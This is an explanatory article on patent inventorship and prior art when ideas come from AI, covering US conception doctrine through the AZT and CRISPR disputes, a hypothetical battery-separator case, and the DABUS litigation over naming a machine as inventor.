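# Inventorship and prior art in patent law when ideas come from AI

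## What a patent requires, and where AI enters

In patent law, inventorship is the question of who made an invention, and prior art is everything that counts as already known when a patent office or court judges whether the invention is new. Both concepts developed around people having ideas and publishing them. Chatbots and AI agents now also supply technical ideas to anyone who asks, sometimes the same idea to several people, which makes it harder to name the inventor and to settle what counts as already known. The difficulty is greatest in the United States, where much depends on conception, the forming of a complete idea of the invention in someone's mind.

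### The patent and its claims

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In most countries, this right lasts until twenty years after the application is filed. In return, the owner must tell the public how the invention works. In the United States, the federal patent statute, *Title 35* of the U.S. Code, makes patents available to "whoever invents or discovers" a new and useful process, machine, manufactured article or composition of matter, or an improvement to one.

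A patent's claims are the numbered sentences that define what others may not make, use or sell. A patent on a new adhesive might begin with a broad claim to the adhesive in any form, followed by narrower claims to one recipe or one way of curing it. Courts judge validity claim by claim, so they can invalidate one claim and uphold another. US law also assesses inventorship claim by claim. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) explains that a person must have contributed to at least one claim to count as an inventor in the US, and that a contribution found only in the description or drawings is not enough. According to the paper, Japan also considers the description and drawings.

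To get a patent, an applicant files a description, claims and, in the United States, an oath or declaration of having invented what the application describes. According to training slides from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO, 2022), an examiner then reads the application, searches for prior art, evaluates the description and claims, and sends the findings to the applicant in letters called office actions. The applicant can argue back or narrow the claims, and several rounds are common. The examiner searches independently, but a law-firm guide on Mondaq notes that applicants and their attorneys must also hand over the relevant information they have. The office normally publishes the application eighteen months after the first filing, whether or not it grants a patent. Applicants worldwide filed 3.7 million applications in 2024, according to a World Intellectual Property Organization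 figure cited in PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026).

This routine reveals very little about how the applicant got the idea. Shchetynin and colleagues point out that most countries do not require applicants to disclose how they made an invention, and that the people named as inventors in the application count as such until someone proves otherwise. An AI system's part in the work will therefore tend to become known late, when a competitor challenges the patent or a colleague claims a share of it.

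The right to a patent starts with the inventor but usually passes to an employer, because most inventors are employees. American employers usually have their engineers agree by contract to assign future inventions. *Artificial Intelligence and Patents* (2026), a survey that the Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property (IPI) designed with Singapore's patent office, explains that in Switzerland, inventions employees make in the course of their duties belong to the employer by law, while the employee keeps the right to be named as inventor. The owner of a patent is therefore usually not the named inventor, but a company can only take over a right that a person had first.

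### Novelty, obviousness and enablement

An invention must be new. Under section 102 of the US statute, a claim fails if, before its effective filing date, someone had patented the invention, described it in a printed publication, used it in public, put it on sale or otherwise made it available to the public. The effective filing date is the day the application was filed, or the day of an earlier application on which it can rely. An application that names another inventor also counts against the claim from the day it was filed, if the patent office later publishes it or grants a patent on it. An inventor can therefore lose a claim because of an application that was not yet public when they filed. An inventor's own disclosures do not count against the claim if they were made within the year before its effective filing date.

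A claim can be new and still fail for obviousness. Section 103 bars a patent if the claimed invention as a whole, despite its differences from the prior art, would have been obvious to the skilled person, an imagined ordinary practitioner of the field. European law states the same requirement positively, by demanding an "inventive step".

Section 103 ends with a sentence Congress wrote in 1952: "Patentability shall not be negated by the manner in which the invention was made." According to the official notes in the U.S. Code, it does not matter whether an invention came from long toil and experimentation or from a flash of genius. As worded, the sentence would also protect an idea that came from a chatbot. But it is part of the rule on obviousness, and it does not help an applicant who has trouble showing that any person was the inventor.

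Third, the application must be enabling, meaning it must teach a skilled person enough to make and use the invention without undue experimentation. BlueIron IP's *Patent Law FAQ* quotes the USPTO's manual for examiners, which says the purpose is to place what the claims cover "generally in the possession of the public". An applicant who can name a promising material but cannot explain how to make it do the job has not met this standard. Enablement also matters for prior art. According to the IPI, an earlier disclosure destroys novelty under Swiss law only if it enables a skilled person to make the invention.

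### From first-to-invent to first-inventor-to-file

All these tests look back from a particular date. The Leahy-Smith America Invents Act, enacted on 16 September 2011, changed which date the United States uses, effective 16 March 2013. The USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Implementing the First Inventor To File Provisions* (2013) describe the change as a conversion from a "first to invent" to a "first inventor to file" system.

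Under the old law, novelty depended on the date of invention. The earlier version of section 102, in the U.S. Code's *Conditions for patentability; novelty and loss of right to patent* (2010), barred a patent if others had known, used, patented or published the invention "before the invention thereof by the applicant". If a journal article described a device in May, an engineer who filed in August could still obtain a patent on the device by proving that she had invented it in April. Her filing would also be in time, because a separate bar applied only to publications more than a year old when the application was filed.

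Dates of conception mattered most when two people had made the same invention independently. Under the old statute, priority then depended on when each had conceived the invention, when each had reduced it to practice (by building or testing it successfully, or by filing an application that described it fully), and how diligently the first to conceive had worked. Say that inventor A conceived a valve in January and had it working in June, while inventor B conceived the same valve in March and had it working in April. Although B finished first, A won if she had worked on the valve with reasonable diligence from just before B's conception in March until her own success in June. If she had put the project aside for the spring, B won. Because a few weeks could decide who got the patent, companies had good reason to keep dated and witnessed laboratory notebooks.

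Under present law, A's notebook would not win her the patent if B filed first. The filing date decides between independent inventors, and the examiner looks for prior art from before that date. The Act also expanded prior art to include public uses and sales anywhere in the world, whereas the old statute counted only those "in this country".

The "first inventor to file" system still requires an inventor. In a press release, the USPTO (2013) stressed that the Act has safeguards to ensure that only an original inventor, or someone to whom the inventor has assigned the right, can receive the patent. A person who learns of an invention from someone else and files first commits what lawyers call derivation, and does not become an inventor by filing. Conception therefore matters much less than it once did for ranking rival inventors by date, but it still determines who qualifies as an inventor,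 which is the question AI complicates.

### Three ways of using AI to find ideas

People use AI to look for technical ideas in roughly three ways, which differ in how much the person has decided before the system produces anything.

In open brainstorming, the person contributes little beyond the problem. She describes it to a chatbot and gets back a list of possible solutions, some well known and some perhaps new. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* mentions uses of this kind, in which researchers turn to ChatGPT to question their ideas, acquire knowledge and generate hypotheses.

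Guided search starts from constraints. The IPI's survey gives an example from drug research, in which a team chooses a biological target and sets limits for binding strength, stability and toxicity. An AI system then generates ten molecules that should meet them. In a larger version, the system ranks 10,000 candidates, and the researchers use their own judgement to narrow these to fifty, then make and test three. The researchers set the limits before the search and choose among the results afterwards, but they do not draw the molecules themselves.

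Agents go further and carry out a chain of steps by themselves, from proposal to test. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes several kinds. Agentic systems plan and run computational research. Self-driving laboratories choose, perform and analyse physical experiments within a set domain. What he calls AI Scientists also form hypotheses and revise them based on the results. An early example is King's own robot Adam, which he and his colleagues described in the 2000s. Adam chose experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses about yeast genes, ran them with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis. Current systems are far more general, and PYMNTS reports that AI agents are at work in drug discovery, chip design and materials research.

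Google's Co-Scientist uses several agents to generate, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. According to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, it took two days to return a top-ranked hypothesis that matched a mechanism a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. For patent law, the match is as interesting as the speed, because people and a machine arrived at the same idea by separate routes.

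An AI-assisted invention is one that a person made with an AI system's help, however large or small the person's share. An AI-generated invention is one whose claimed idea an AI system formed, with no human conceiving it. Brainstorming and guided search can each lead to either kind, depending on what the person does with the AI system's output. A fully autonomous agent is the most likely source of AI-generated inventions.

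It is hard to measure how many people work like this. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that about 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, sending some 8.4 million messages. The company analysed a random sample of anonymised conversations from 2025 and counted a prompt as advanced if it was research-oriented and took graduate-level or research-level expertise to answer well. Weekly advanced messages grew by about 47% over the year. The figures include students and cover coding, data analysis and reading as well as the search for ideas, so they set an upper limit on inventive use of this one product.

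Industry surveys have a similar weakness. In PatSnap's *R&D Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), 92% of more than 200 senior R&D leaders reported moderate or extensive use of AI in their work. But PatSnap sells software to R&D departments, and the figure does not separate using AI to find ideas from using it for paperwork.

Surveys that do separate the tasks are older, and their results are mixed. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, reports that testing ideas was already among the most common uses of AI for the 6,215 German researchers surveyed in June 2024. Company researchers were warier. Of the 122 surveyed by the scientific publisher Elsevier for its *Corporate Researcher of the Future*, 47% would not use AI to generate hypotheses, according to IT Brief New Zealand. That sample is small and models have improved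 a great deal since, so the 47% is weak evidence about company laboratories today.

### The battery separator example

A hypothetical case, set in 2026, shows how these rules work together. A battery separator is the thin porous film that keeps a battery's two electrodes apart. If the film shrinks when it gets hot, the electrodes can touch and short-circuit the battery. An engineer wants to prevent this.

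| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | The engineer asks a chatbot how to stop a separator shrinking when hot. It lists thirty coatings, and she picks number 17. |
| 10 April | By now her tests have found a thickness range in which the coating works. |
| 20 April | She shares the chat by public link. |
| 1 June | A rival who got the same suggestion files a patent application. |
| 1 September | The engineer files her own application. |

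Her application has three claims. Claim 1 covers the coating, an idea that came from the chatbot. Claim 2 covers the thickness range, which she found by testing. Claim 3 covers a way of applying the coating that she had in mind before the chat.

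## Conception, the mental act that makes someone an inventor in US law

For each of her three claims, whether the engineer can name herself as inventor depends on whether she conceived what the claim covers. American courts take the definition of conception from *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), a ruling by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases. An inventor conceives by forming in her mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" as she will later put it into practice. The wording comes from an 1890 patent treatise.

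Conception happens in a mind, and a document that fully describes the invention is only evidence that someone had the idea by the time they wrote it. Courts cannot look into a mind, so they require evidence of this kind in addition to the inventor's own word. A person who claims to be the inventor must have thought of the invention herself, and showing that any competent chemist could have thought of it is not enough. *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) made clear that the inventor must also be human.

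An idea is definite and permanent when the inventor has settled on a particular solution. A general goal or a research plan is not enough. If the engineer had decided to "try some ceramics", she would have had only a plan. An idea that changes with every failed experiment is not permanent. The inventor's reasons do not matter, so she may settle on a solution because of a theory, a hunch or nothing she can name.

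The idea is complete when it includes every feature of the claim. For a new chemical compound, the inventor must have in mind its structure and a workable way of making it; knowing what the compound should do is not enough. The idea is "operative" if it is precise enough for a person of ordinary skill to carry out without extensive research. It can be operative before the inventor knows that it works, because finding that out is part of reduction to practice.

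### Who invented the use of AZT against AIDS

The court decided most of the Burroughs Wellcome case by distinguishing between having an idea and knowing that it works. In 1984, after scientists had identified HIV as the cause of AIDS, the drug company Burroughs Wellcome began testing compounds on two related mouse viruses. On 29 October, company scientist Janet Rideout picked AZT and several other compounds for these tests. AZT was active against both viruses at low concentrations.

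Samuel Broder's group at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, tested compounds on live HIV, which the company did not do. On 4 February 1985 the company sent Broder a sample labelled only "Compound S". By 6 February the company had drafted a patent application that described how to treat HIV patients with AZT, including the doses. Broder's colleague Mitsuya tested the sample in mid-February and found that it worked against HIV. The company heard the result on 20 February and filed its application on 16 March.

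Years later, the generic drug makers Barr Laboratories and Novopharm wanted to sell their own versions. They argued that the NIH scientists were co-inventors, which would have given the government a share in the patents. Barr already had a licence to that share, but it depended on a court finding that NIH was a co-inventor, according to Citeline's *Barr Labs Granted Nonexclusive AZT License by NIH*, which also quotes NIH's director as saying that its scientists had made "vital contributions".

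Barr and Novopharm argued that in a field as unpredictable as AIDS research, nobody can have more than a hope until an experiment gives reason to expect success. The Federal Circuit rejected this argument. The company's scientists had chosen the drug, the disease and the dosage, and had written them down in a draft that a skilled person could have worked from. It did not matter whether the mouse tests gave them good reason for optimism. The judges accepted that Broder and Mitsuya had been more than a "pair of hands", since very few other people could have interpreted the results. But the two were not joint inventors on the five patents on using AZT to treat HIV infection, because their brief testing had only confirmed an idea that was already complete.

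The sixth patent, which was harder to decide, claimed the use of AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. No document from before the first patient study mentioned that the company's inventors expected such a rise, and Broder testified that nobody had known whether the cells could recover. The court sent this patent back for trial. Judge Lourie dissented, reasoning that nobody can treat a patient with AZT without also producing this effect. He compared the majority's position to calling aspirin for pain one invention and the way aspirin relieves pain another. Under the majority's approach, the wording of a claim is very important, because the same people can be the inventors of a treatment and still have to prove separately that they had its effect in mind.

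### Must an inventor know that the idea will work?

The same question arose again in the long dispute over CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing technique in which RNA molecules guide a protein called Cas9 to where it cuts DNA. A group led by Jennifer Doudna of the University of California and Emmanuelle Charpentier had joined the two guiding RNAs into one and used this "single guide" to cut DNA in a test tube. The dispute was about using the technique in eukaryotic cells, such as those of animals and plants. The old first-to-invent rules still govern the case.

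On 1 March 2012, Martin Jinek of the California group sketched the system in his notebook, with a label for the target DNA in a mammalian cell. By the end of May he had a plan for testing it in human cells, and in June the group presented the single guide at a conference and in the journal *Science*. Feng Zhang of the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, learned of it on 26 June and began his own tests. On 5 October he submitted a paper reporting success in eukaryotic cells. The California group's human-cell tests looked promising in August, failed several times over the following weeks and succeeded at the end of October. To win, the California group had to show that its scientists had conceived the invention before 5 October.

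In 2022, the patent office's tribunal, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, found that they had not. It relied almost entirely on emails in which the scientists doubted their results and suggested changes. In *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc.* (2025), the Federal Circuit set that finding aside. The judges repeated that inventors need not know that their invention will work, and faulted the board for confusing conception with reduction to practice. They held that doubts matter only if they lead the scientists to change the original idea substantially. They also said the board should have considered whether a person of ordinary skill could have made the system work with routine methods, and whether other laboratories' successes were evidence of this. Five outside laboratories, including Zhang's, had reported success between July and December 2012.

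The court placed conception between a "general hope" and certainty. It explained the lower limit with an older case, *Hitzeman v. Rutter* (2001), in which a scientist had claimed that yeast cells would assemble a protein into particles. He had only a "bare hope", because nobody had ever got yeast to do this or knew a method that would.

California nevertheless lost again in the Patent Trial and Appeal Board's *Decision on Priority* (2026), issued on 26 March. The judges considered the other laboratories but concluded that those laboratories had more than ordinary skill. They also reread the emails, this time for changes to the idea. As late as October 2012, Doudna and Jinek were discussing other designs for the guide RNA and whether to adapt the Cas9 gene for human cells. The claim does not mention such details, but the board counted them as part of the conception because the system had to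 work in a eukaryotic cell and the details affected whether it did. The board also took the group's seven months of diligent experiments as a sign that more than ordinary skill had been necessary. The accompanying Patent Trial and Appeal Board's *Judgment* (2026) refused California's claims in fourteen applications.

Commentators disagree about both rulings. The patent lawyer Noonan (2025) read the appeal decision as "almost a mandate" for California. After California lost again, Noonan (2026) objected in *The Decision on Priority* that all the successful laboratories had used the single guide, which none of them had recognised before California disclosed it. He expected another appeal. Sherkow (2025) took the other side in *A "Bare Hope of a Result"*, criticising the appeal decision as self-contradictory and in tension with the doctrine of conception. He told Bloomberg Law, in Shapiro's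 *Federal Circuit CRISPR Patent Remand Ignites 'Conception' Debate*, that if the first group doubted its idea and others got it to work, then "maybe others invented your invention".

Both rulings start from the rule that doubt alone does not defeat conception, but they leave unclear how much trial and error an inventor can go through before a court decides her idea was incomplete at the start. A chatbot user who receives a plausible suggestion and spends months making it work faces the same uncertainty.

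### When the idea and the success arrive together

Sometimes nobody can have the complete idea until an experiment succeeds, which lawyers call simultaneous conception and reduction to practice. The doctrine goes back to *Smith v. Bousquet* (1940), a contest over the use of two known compounds as insecticides. Before the tests, neither side had in mind which insects the compounds might kill or how to apply them, so neither had conceived a complete invention. In *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), scientists looking for the DNA that encodes a human protein could not conceive that DNA before they knew its sequence. Several companies had tried and failed to isolate it.

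Barr wanted to extend the doctrine to every unpredictable field. The Federal Circuit refused, because the doctrine applies when an experiment fills a gap in the idea itself, not when someone has a complete idea and merely lacks proof. Lourie objected even to this version, because he thought later failures cannot undo an idea that was complete when someone had it. Noonan thinks the CRISPR board applied the doctrine without naming it when it treated the difficulty of working in eukaryotic cells as a reason to wait for an experimental success.

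An inventor must also recognise what she has made, so a laboratory can get a successful result before anyone there has the invention in mind. On 8 August 2012, a scientist working with the California group ran a gene-editing test on zebrafish embryos, and about one in thirty lacked eyes, the sign of a successful edit. A colleague wrote the next day that "we shouldn't be overexcited now", and slides from later that month included a warning that the defects might have another cause. The board did not accept the test as a reduction to practice.

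Recognition is necessary but may not be sufficient. US law has a separate patent for new plant varieties, and the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) cites *In re Beineke* (2012) for the rule that an applicant for one must have contributed to creating the plant and recognized that it is unique. Someone who merely finds a remarkable tree and understands its value cannot patent it. This rule rests on the plant patent statute, and courts have not extended it to coatings or enzymes.

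### Does understanding a complete answer count as conceiving it?

Suppose the chatbot gives the engineer a complete answer that names the coating and its ingredients and explains how to make it and apply it to the separator. She understands the answer and decides to use it. Her idea is now as definite as the one in the AZT draft, but has she conceived it?

If the chatbot gives her a hint and she works out the rest, the complete idea first forms in her mind, and she is the inventor on any reading of the cases. The difficulty arises only if the chatbot's answer is complete, in which case two views are possible.

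On the adoption view, she has conceived the invention. The argument runs as follows:

1. To conceive an invention is to form a definite and permanent idea of it, complete in every feature.
2. It makes no difference where the inventor got her information.
3. A person who understands a complete answer and settles on it has formed such an idea.
4. She is therefore the inventor, unless another person conceived the invention first and told her about it.

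The second premise has long had support in case law, which the USPTO cites in guidance that likens AI systems to laboratory tools. In *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1853), a case about the telegraph, the Supreme Court wrote that it did not matter whether an inventor learned from books or from conversation with experts. Under *Shatterproof Glass v. Libbey-Owens Ford* (1985), inventors may use "the services, ideas, and aid of others". In *Hess v. Advanced Cardiovascular Systems* (1997), the Federal Circuit quoted *Morse* in rejecting the co-inventorship claim of an engineer who had advised two doctors on materials for a heart catheter.

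The strongest objection is that these inventors received help with an invention, whereas the engineer receives the whole invention. Morse took scientific knowledge from others but put his telegraph together himself. The cases therefore support the second premise only for help of this kind, and the argument needs it to hold for complete inventions. The third premise is also doubtful. A student who reads how a transistor works also has a definite and permanent idea of the transistor, and nobody would say that she conceived it. A defender of the adoption view can reply that the student fails because someone else invented the transistor and published it, whereas nobody else has invented or published what a chatbot newly produces. But this reply makes conception depend on what other people have done, although the definition mentions only what happens in the inventor's mind.

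On the origination view, the engineer has not conceived the coating:

1. Only an original inventor can get a patent, and section 115 of the statute requires each inventor to declare that she believes she is one.
2. A person who receives a complete idea from someone else is not its original inventor, however well she understands it.
3. Understanding a complete idea is therefore different from conceiving it.
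4. What disqualifies her is that the idea reached her complete, and this is equally true when it comes from a chatbot.

The second premise is the rule against derivation. The accuser must prove that he conceived the invention first and communicated it to the other person fully enough for someone of ordinary skill to build and operate it. California also made this argument, alleging that Zhang had received the single-guide design from a scientist who was reviewing the group's unpublished paper. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board rejected the charge because it had already found that California's idea was incomplete in June 2012, so California had no complete idea to communicate at that time.

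The origination view is weakest at its fourth premise. Derivation requires that another person conceived the invention first. A chatbot is not a person and cannot conceive in the legal sense, so the engineer has taken nothing from an earlier inventor. Recent case law fits this objection. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Independent Conception Standard for AIA Derivation* reports on *Global Health Solutions v. Selner* (2025), the Federal Circuit's first ruling on derivation proceedings under the present statute. Two former collaborators had filed applications for the same wound ointment four days apart. The court held that the first to file could defeat a derivation claim by showing that he had conceived the invention independently, even if the other had conceived it earlier. In this form, the rule protects one inventor from another and does not disqualify a person who learned the idea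 from a machine.

The rule against derivation shows that understanding an idea is not always enough to make someone its inventor, which is a problem for the adoption view. But the rule does not show that getting the idea from a machine disqualifies a person as getting it from a colleague would. The disagreement is therefore about whether "original" means only that no other person had the idea first and passed it on, or also that the inventor worked out some part of it herself.

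No statute chooses between the two views, and no appellate ruling, including any from 2026, is known to have done so.

### The two views applied

On the adoption view, the engineer conceived the coating in claim 1 when she understood number 17 on the chatbot's list of thirty and settled on it, provided that the suggestion was specific enough to carry out. If number 17 was just "a ceramic layer", she had no complete idea to adopt and would have conceived the coating later, through her own work on its composition. On the origination view, if the suggestion was detailed, she had nothing left to conceive and is not the inventor of claim 1.

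The engineer could answer that choosing from a list is itself inventive. The AZT case supports her only partly, because although Rideout also chose among existing compounds, it was the company's scientists who connected AZT with HIV. Here the chatbot connected the coating with the shrinking separator. If the thirty coatings had come from a general catalogue and the engineer had realized herself that one of them would keep a separator from shrinking, she would be the inventor under both views. Testing all thirty would not change the result much, since under the AZT ruling a test that confirms a complete idea counts as reduction to practice.

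Both views favour the engineer on claim 2, the thickness range. The chatbot did not propose the range, and she could not have known it before her tests, so conception and reduction to practice happened together, by 10 April. She must have every feature of the claim in mind, including the coating, but combining a coating learned from outside with a range she found herself is close to what *Morse* allows. Whether the range was obvious is a separate question.

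**Claim 3**, the method of application, is also hers on both views if she can prove that she had the method in mind before the chat. Its date is less certain, because if the claim is limited to applying this particular coating, her idea was not complete until she chose the coating on 3 March. She would then have completed the invention by combining her earlier method with a coating from the chatbot.

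A person who asks an AI for a separator that does not shrink has stated only a goal, and at that point she has conceived nothing. On the adoption view, she can still become the inventor by reading the answer and settling on it, whereas on the origination view she must add something that the answer lacks.

When a prompt sets tight technical constraints, inventorship depends largely on what those constraints describe. Suppose the engineer specifies the coating material, the particle size, the binder and the curing temperature, and asks the model only to calculate a mixing ratio that any skilled person could work out. She had the complete idea before the model replied, so she is the inventor under both views.

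A drug researcher may set exact limits on how a molecule must behave and still have no idea of its structure. Under *Amgen*, she has not conceived the molecule. She can adopt the structure when an AI model produces it, but on the origination view she did not originate it. Masanka (2026), in *The Human Element*, suggests that inventors may be able to show their part in conception through specific prompts, the selection of training data or the refinement of outputs. This is sound advice if the prompt or the refinement supplies a feature of the claim. A prompt that describes only the desired result does not meet the test for conceiving a chemical compound, even if it is long and expert.

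In June 2026, the law firm Sterne Kessler described an extreme hypothetical in which a laboratory combines a generative model with robots to propose experiments, run them and learn from the results without human help. The system finds an enzyme mutation that increases the enzyme's activity twenty-fold. No scientist proposed the mutation or had the sequence in mind. A person started the system and read the result. The firm concludes that this "may be a no-inventor case", and on the origination view it clearly is one.

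On the adoption view, the scientist who reads the report and understands the mutation could be its inventor. The robots finished their tests before any person had the idea, but this need not defeat her claim. Her defender could say that a success counts only once a person recognises it, so that conception and reduction to practice both happen when she reads the report. But then the inventor may be whoever reads the report first. If a night-shift technician reads it before the scientist who designed the laboratory, the technician has the better claim, despite having contributed nothing. The origination view avoids this result but leaves a useful enzyme without an inventor.

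## Whether a machine can be the inventor

If a robotic laboratory finds a useful enzyme that no person conceived, one option is to name the machine as the inventor. The American engineer Stephen Thaler has tried to do this since 2018, seeking patents on the same two inventions in eighteen jurisdictions. He argues that a machine can be an inventor and that its owner can hold the patent. Courts and patent offices have rejected this almost everywhere, though for different reasons, and none tested his claim that the machine had done the inventing.

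### DABUS and its two inventions

Thaler's system, DABUS, is built from artificial neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on the way brain cells connect. The Federal Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022) expands the name as "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience", while the Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) gives the last two words as "Unified Science".

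The Australian judgment quotes Thaler's account of how DABUS works, although nobody put that account into evidence. Programmers usually train a neural network by adjusting its connections to reduce its errors. In DABUS, according to Thaler, many small networks that hold memories link into chains, each representing an idea. When a chain connects to a network that holds memories of important consequences, the system strengthens or weakens the chain, depending on the advantages the idea seems to offer.

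One of the two inventions is a food or drink container with a fractal wall, whose pattern repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The wall has an even thickness, so each pit on the inside is a bulge on the outside. Several containers can lock together, and the bumpy surface improves grip and lets heat pass through faster. The other invention is an emergency beacon that flickers about four times a second, in an irregular rhythm with a set fractal dimension. The application calls this light a "neural flame" and describes it as better at catching attention than other lights nearby.

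Thaler filed for the container in the United Kingdom on 17 October 2018 and for the beacon on 7 November, stating on the forms that he was not the inventor. He named DABUS as the inventor in July 2019. The Artificial Inventor Project, which presents Thaler's side of the dispute, explains that the British office can examine an invention before it deals with formalities. Both inventions passed a preliminary examination for novelty and inventive step, so any later refusal would concern only the inventor. In September 2019 Thaler combined the two in one application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets applicants use a single filing as the basis for applications in many countries.

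The project says it names the machine for the sake of candour. In the United States and Canada, a false statement about inventorship can be a crime, and the project thinks that people who take credit for inventive work they did not do are being unfair to human inventors. The UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) also describes the applications as test cases, which Thaler meant to establish that AI systems can make inventions and that their owners can patent them.

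Naming DABUS as the inventor immediately complicated Thaler's paperwork. American law requires a declaration from the inventor, so Thaler submitted one on DABUS's behalf, along with a document assigning DABUS's rights to himself. In Europe, he first described himself as DABUS's employer and a few days later as its successor in title (someone who has taken over another's right). The European Patent Office's *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021), usually cited as J 8/20, records that he also declared that machines "cannot own property".

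### Thaler's argument

Thaler and his lawyers made much the same argument in every country:

1. DABUS formed the idea of each invention, and no human did.
2. Patent law nowhere requires an inventor to be human.
3. The owner of a machine owns what it produces, including its inventions and the right to patent them.
4. Patents on such inventions encourage people to build inventive machines and to publish the results, which is the purpose of patent law.
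5. Thaler owns DABUS, so he is entitled to patents that name DABUS as the inventor.

Thaler never asked for DABUS to own anything. His argument treats DABUS as an employed inventor and Thaler as the employer. In the United States, he also maintained that he had contributed nothing to the conception of the inventions and that any skilled person could have put DABUS's output into practice. If so, the idea was already complete and operative when DABUS produced it, and it fell short of the American definition of conception only because it was not formed in a human mind.

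### Does the law require a human inventor?

In the United States, the answer depended on the word "individual" in the patent statute. Since 2011, the statute has defined the inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter, or the individuals who did so jointly. The Supreme Court had already held, in a non-patent case, that "individual" in a statute means a human being unless Congress has indicated otherwise. The Federal Circuit found no such indication. The section on declarations uses "himself or herself" and never "itself". Congress has also defined "person" and "whoever" to include companies "as well as individuals", which implies that an individual is not a company. The judges saw no need to look beyond the text, and they declined to discuss the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems.

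Thaler pointed out that under section 101, "whoever" invents something new and useful may obtain a patent. The court replied that the same section also requires meeting the conditions in the rest of the statute, including the definition of an inventor. He also relied on the 1952 sentence in section 103 about the manner of making an invention, but the court said it cannot override a provision on who may be an inventor. His constitutional argument, that patents must promote progress, failed because the Constitution only gives Congress the power to pass patent laws and lets Congress choose their terms.

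Other countries' statutes do not use "individual" in this way, so their judges had to rely more on the structure of the law. The British Patents Act of 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. Lord Kitchin, writing for all five judges of the UK Supreme Court, gave "deviser" its ordinary meaning, a person who devises something, and found that the rest of the Act fits no other reading. Every judge who heard the British case agreed that an inventor must be a person.

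The European Patent Convention, under which the European Patent Office grants patents, does not define "inventor". The Office's Legal Board of Appeal consulted dictionaries and then considered the reasons for naming an inventor. According to the text of the decision in Just Patent Law's *J 8/20* (2022), the main reasons are to protect the inventor's rights, to help enforce claims for compensation and to show who is entitled to the patent. Naming a machine without legal capacity serves none of these purposes. The board decided the container and beacon cases on the same day, and the European Patent Office's *J 0009/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS II)* (2021) reaches the same result for the beacon.

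In Japan, the Intellectual Property High Court (2025) took the wording of the application requirements as a sign that an inventor must be human. Applicants can be identified by a *shimei*, a human being's full name, or a *meishō*, an organisation's name, but the statute mentions only a *shimei* for the inventor. The court also reasoned that the right to a patent exists only because the Patent Act creates it, and that the Act does so only for inventions by humans. Thaler had argued that the Act contains no rule against AI inventions, but on this reasoning the Act would have to provide for them.

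Thaler won only one case about naming a machine as inventor, in Australia in July 2021. Justice Beach of the Federal Court reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "dishwasher" or "lawnmower", and that an agent can be a person or a thing. "Computer", for example, once meant a person who calculates and came to mean a machine that does so. He found nothing in the Australian Act that limits the word "inventor" to humans. Parliament had declared that the Act was meant to promote innovation, so he thought it would be strange if a new and useful product could have no inventor.

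Five judges of the Federal Court of Australia reversed the decision of Beach, a judge of the same court, in April 2022. Under section 15 of the Australian Act, a patent can go only to the inventor or to someone whose entitlement comes from the inventor. The judges read this section in light of patent history back to the Statute of Monopolies of 1624, which allowed patents for the "true and first Inventor", and concluded that the right to a patent begins with human effort. They also thought Beach had started from the policy he preferred and then treated it as the purpose of the Act. Australia's highest court declined to hear a further appeal, which ended the application there, according to Managing IP's *Australia's top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling*.

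The judges explain that English law once treated a person who brought an invention home from abroad as its "true and first inventor", although he had devised nothing, because travel was dangerous and the country gained something new to it. The practice later died out, but it shows that "inventor" has at times covered people who did not have the idea themselves. This history does not support naming a machine as inventor, though it could interest a legislature that wanted to reward the person who finds a good idea in a machine's output.

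Beach was right that English speakers use nouns like "dishwasher" for machines, but the law expects an inventor to be able to sign a declaration and transfer a right. Congress could remove the obstacle in *Thaler v. Vidal* by changing one definition. In Britain, Europe, Australia and Japan, a new definition would not be enough, because the legislature would also have to decide how a right to the patent arises and who receives it.

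### Does the owner of a machine own its inventions?

Thaler relied on accession, the old rule by which the owner of a cow also owns its calf and the owner of a tree owns its fruit. The Artificial Inventor Project adds modern examples, such as objects from a 3D printer and bitcoin from a computer set up to mine it. Section 7 of the British Patents Act allows a patent to go to someone who was entitled to the invention under a "rule of law" when it was made, and Thaler argued that accession is such a rule.

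The UK Supreme Court rejected Thaler's claim for two reasons. First, section 7 limits who can receive a patent to the inventor, certain people who rank ahead of the inventor, such as an employer, and the successors of either, "and to no other person". All of these rights depend on there being an inventor, and DABUS was not one, so Thaler had nobody to claim through. Second, accession applies to tangible property that produces other tangible property. DABUS produced concepts and descriptions, and the court saw "no principled basis" for extending the rule to them.

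The judgment does not explain further why ideas should be different, but one good reason is that there is only one calf, so the law has to decide who gets it. Any number of people can use the shape of a container at the same time, so the law does not have to choose between them. Bitcoin is a harder example because it is also intangible. But whoever controls the digital key to a bitcoin already has it, while a patent is a right to stop everyone else from doing something and exists only because a state grants it.

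The Japanese judges took a similar view of the "fruits" of property under the Civil Code. Fruits are either the products that a thing yields in its intended use or the money and goods received for letting someone else use it, and a right to a patent is neither. The Intellectual Property High Court added that because an invention is information, only the Patent Act or another specific statute can determine what rights exist in it.

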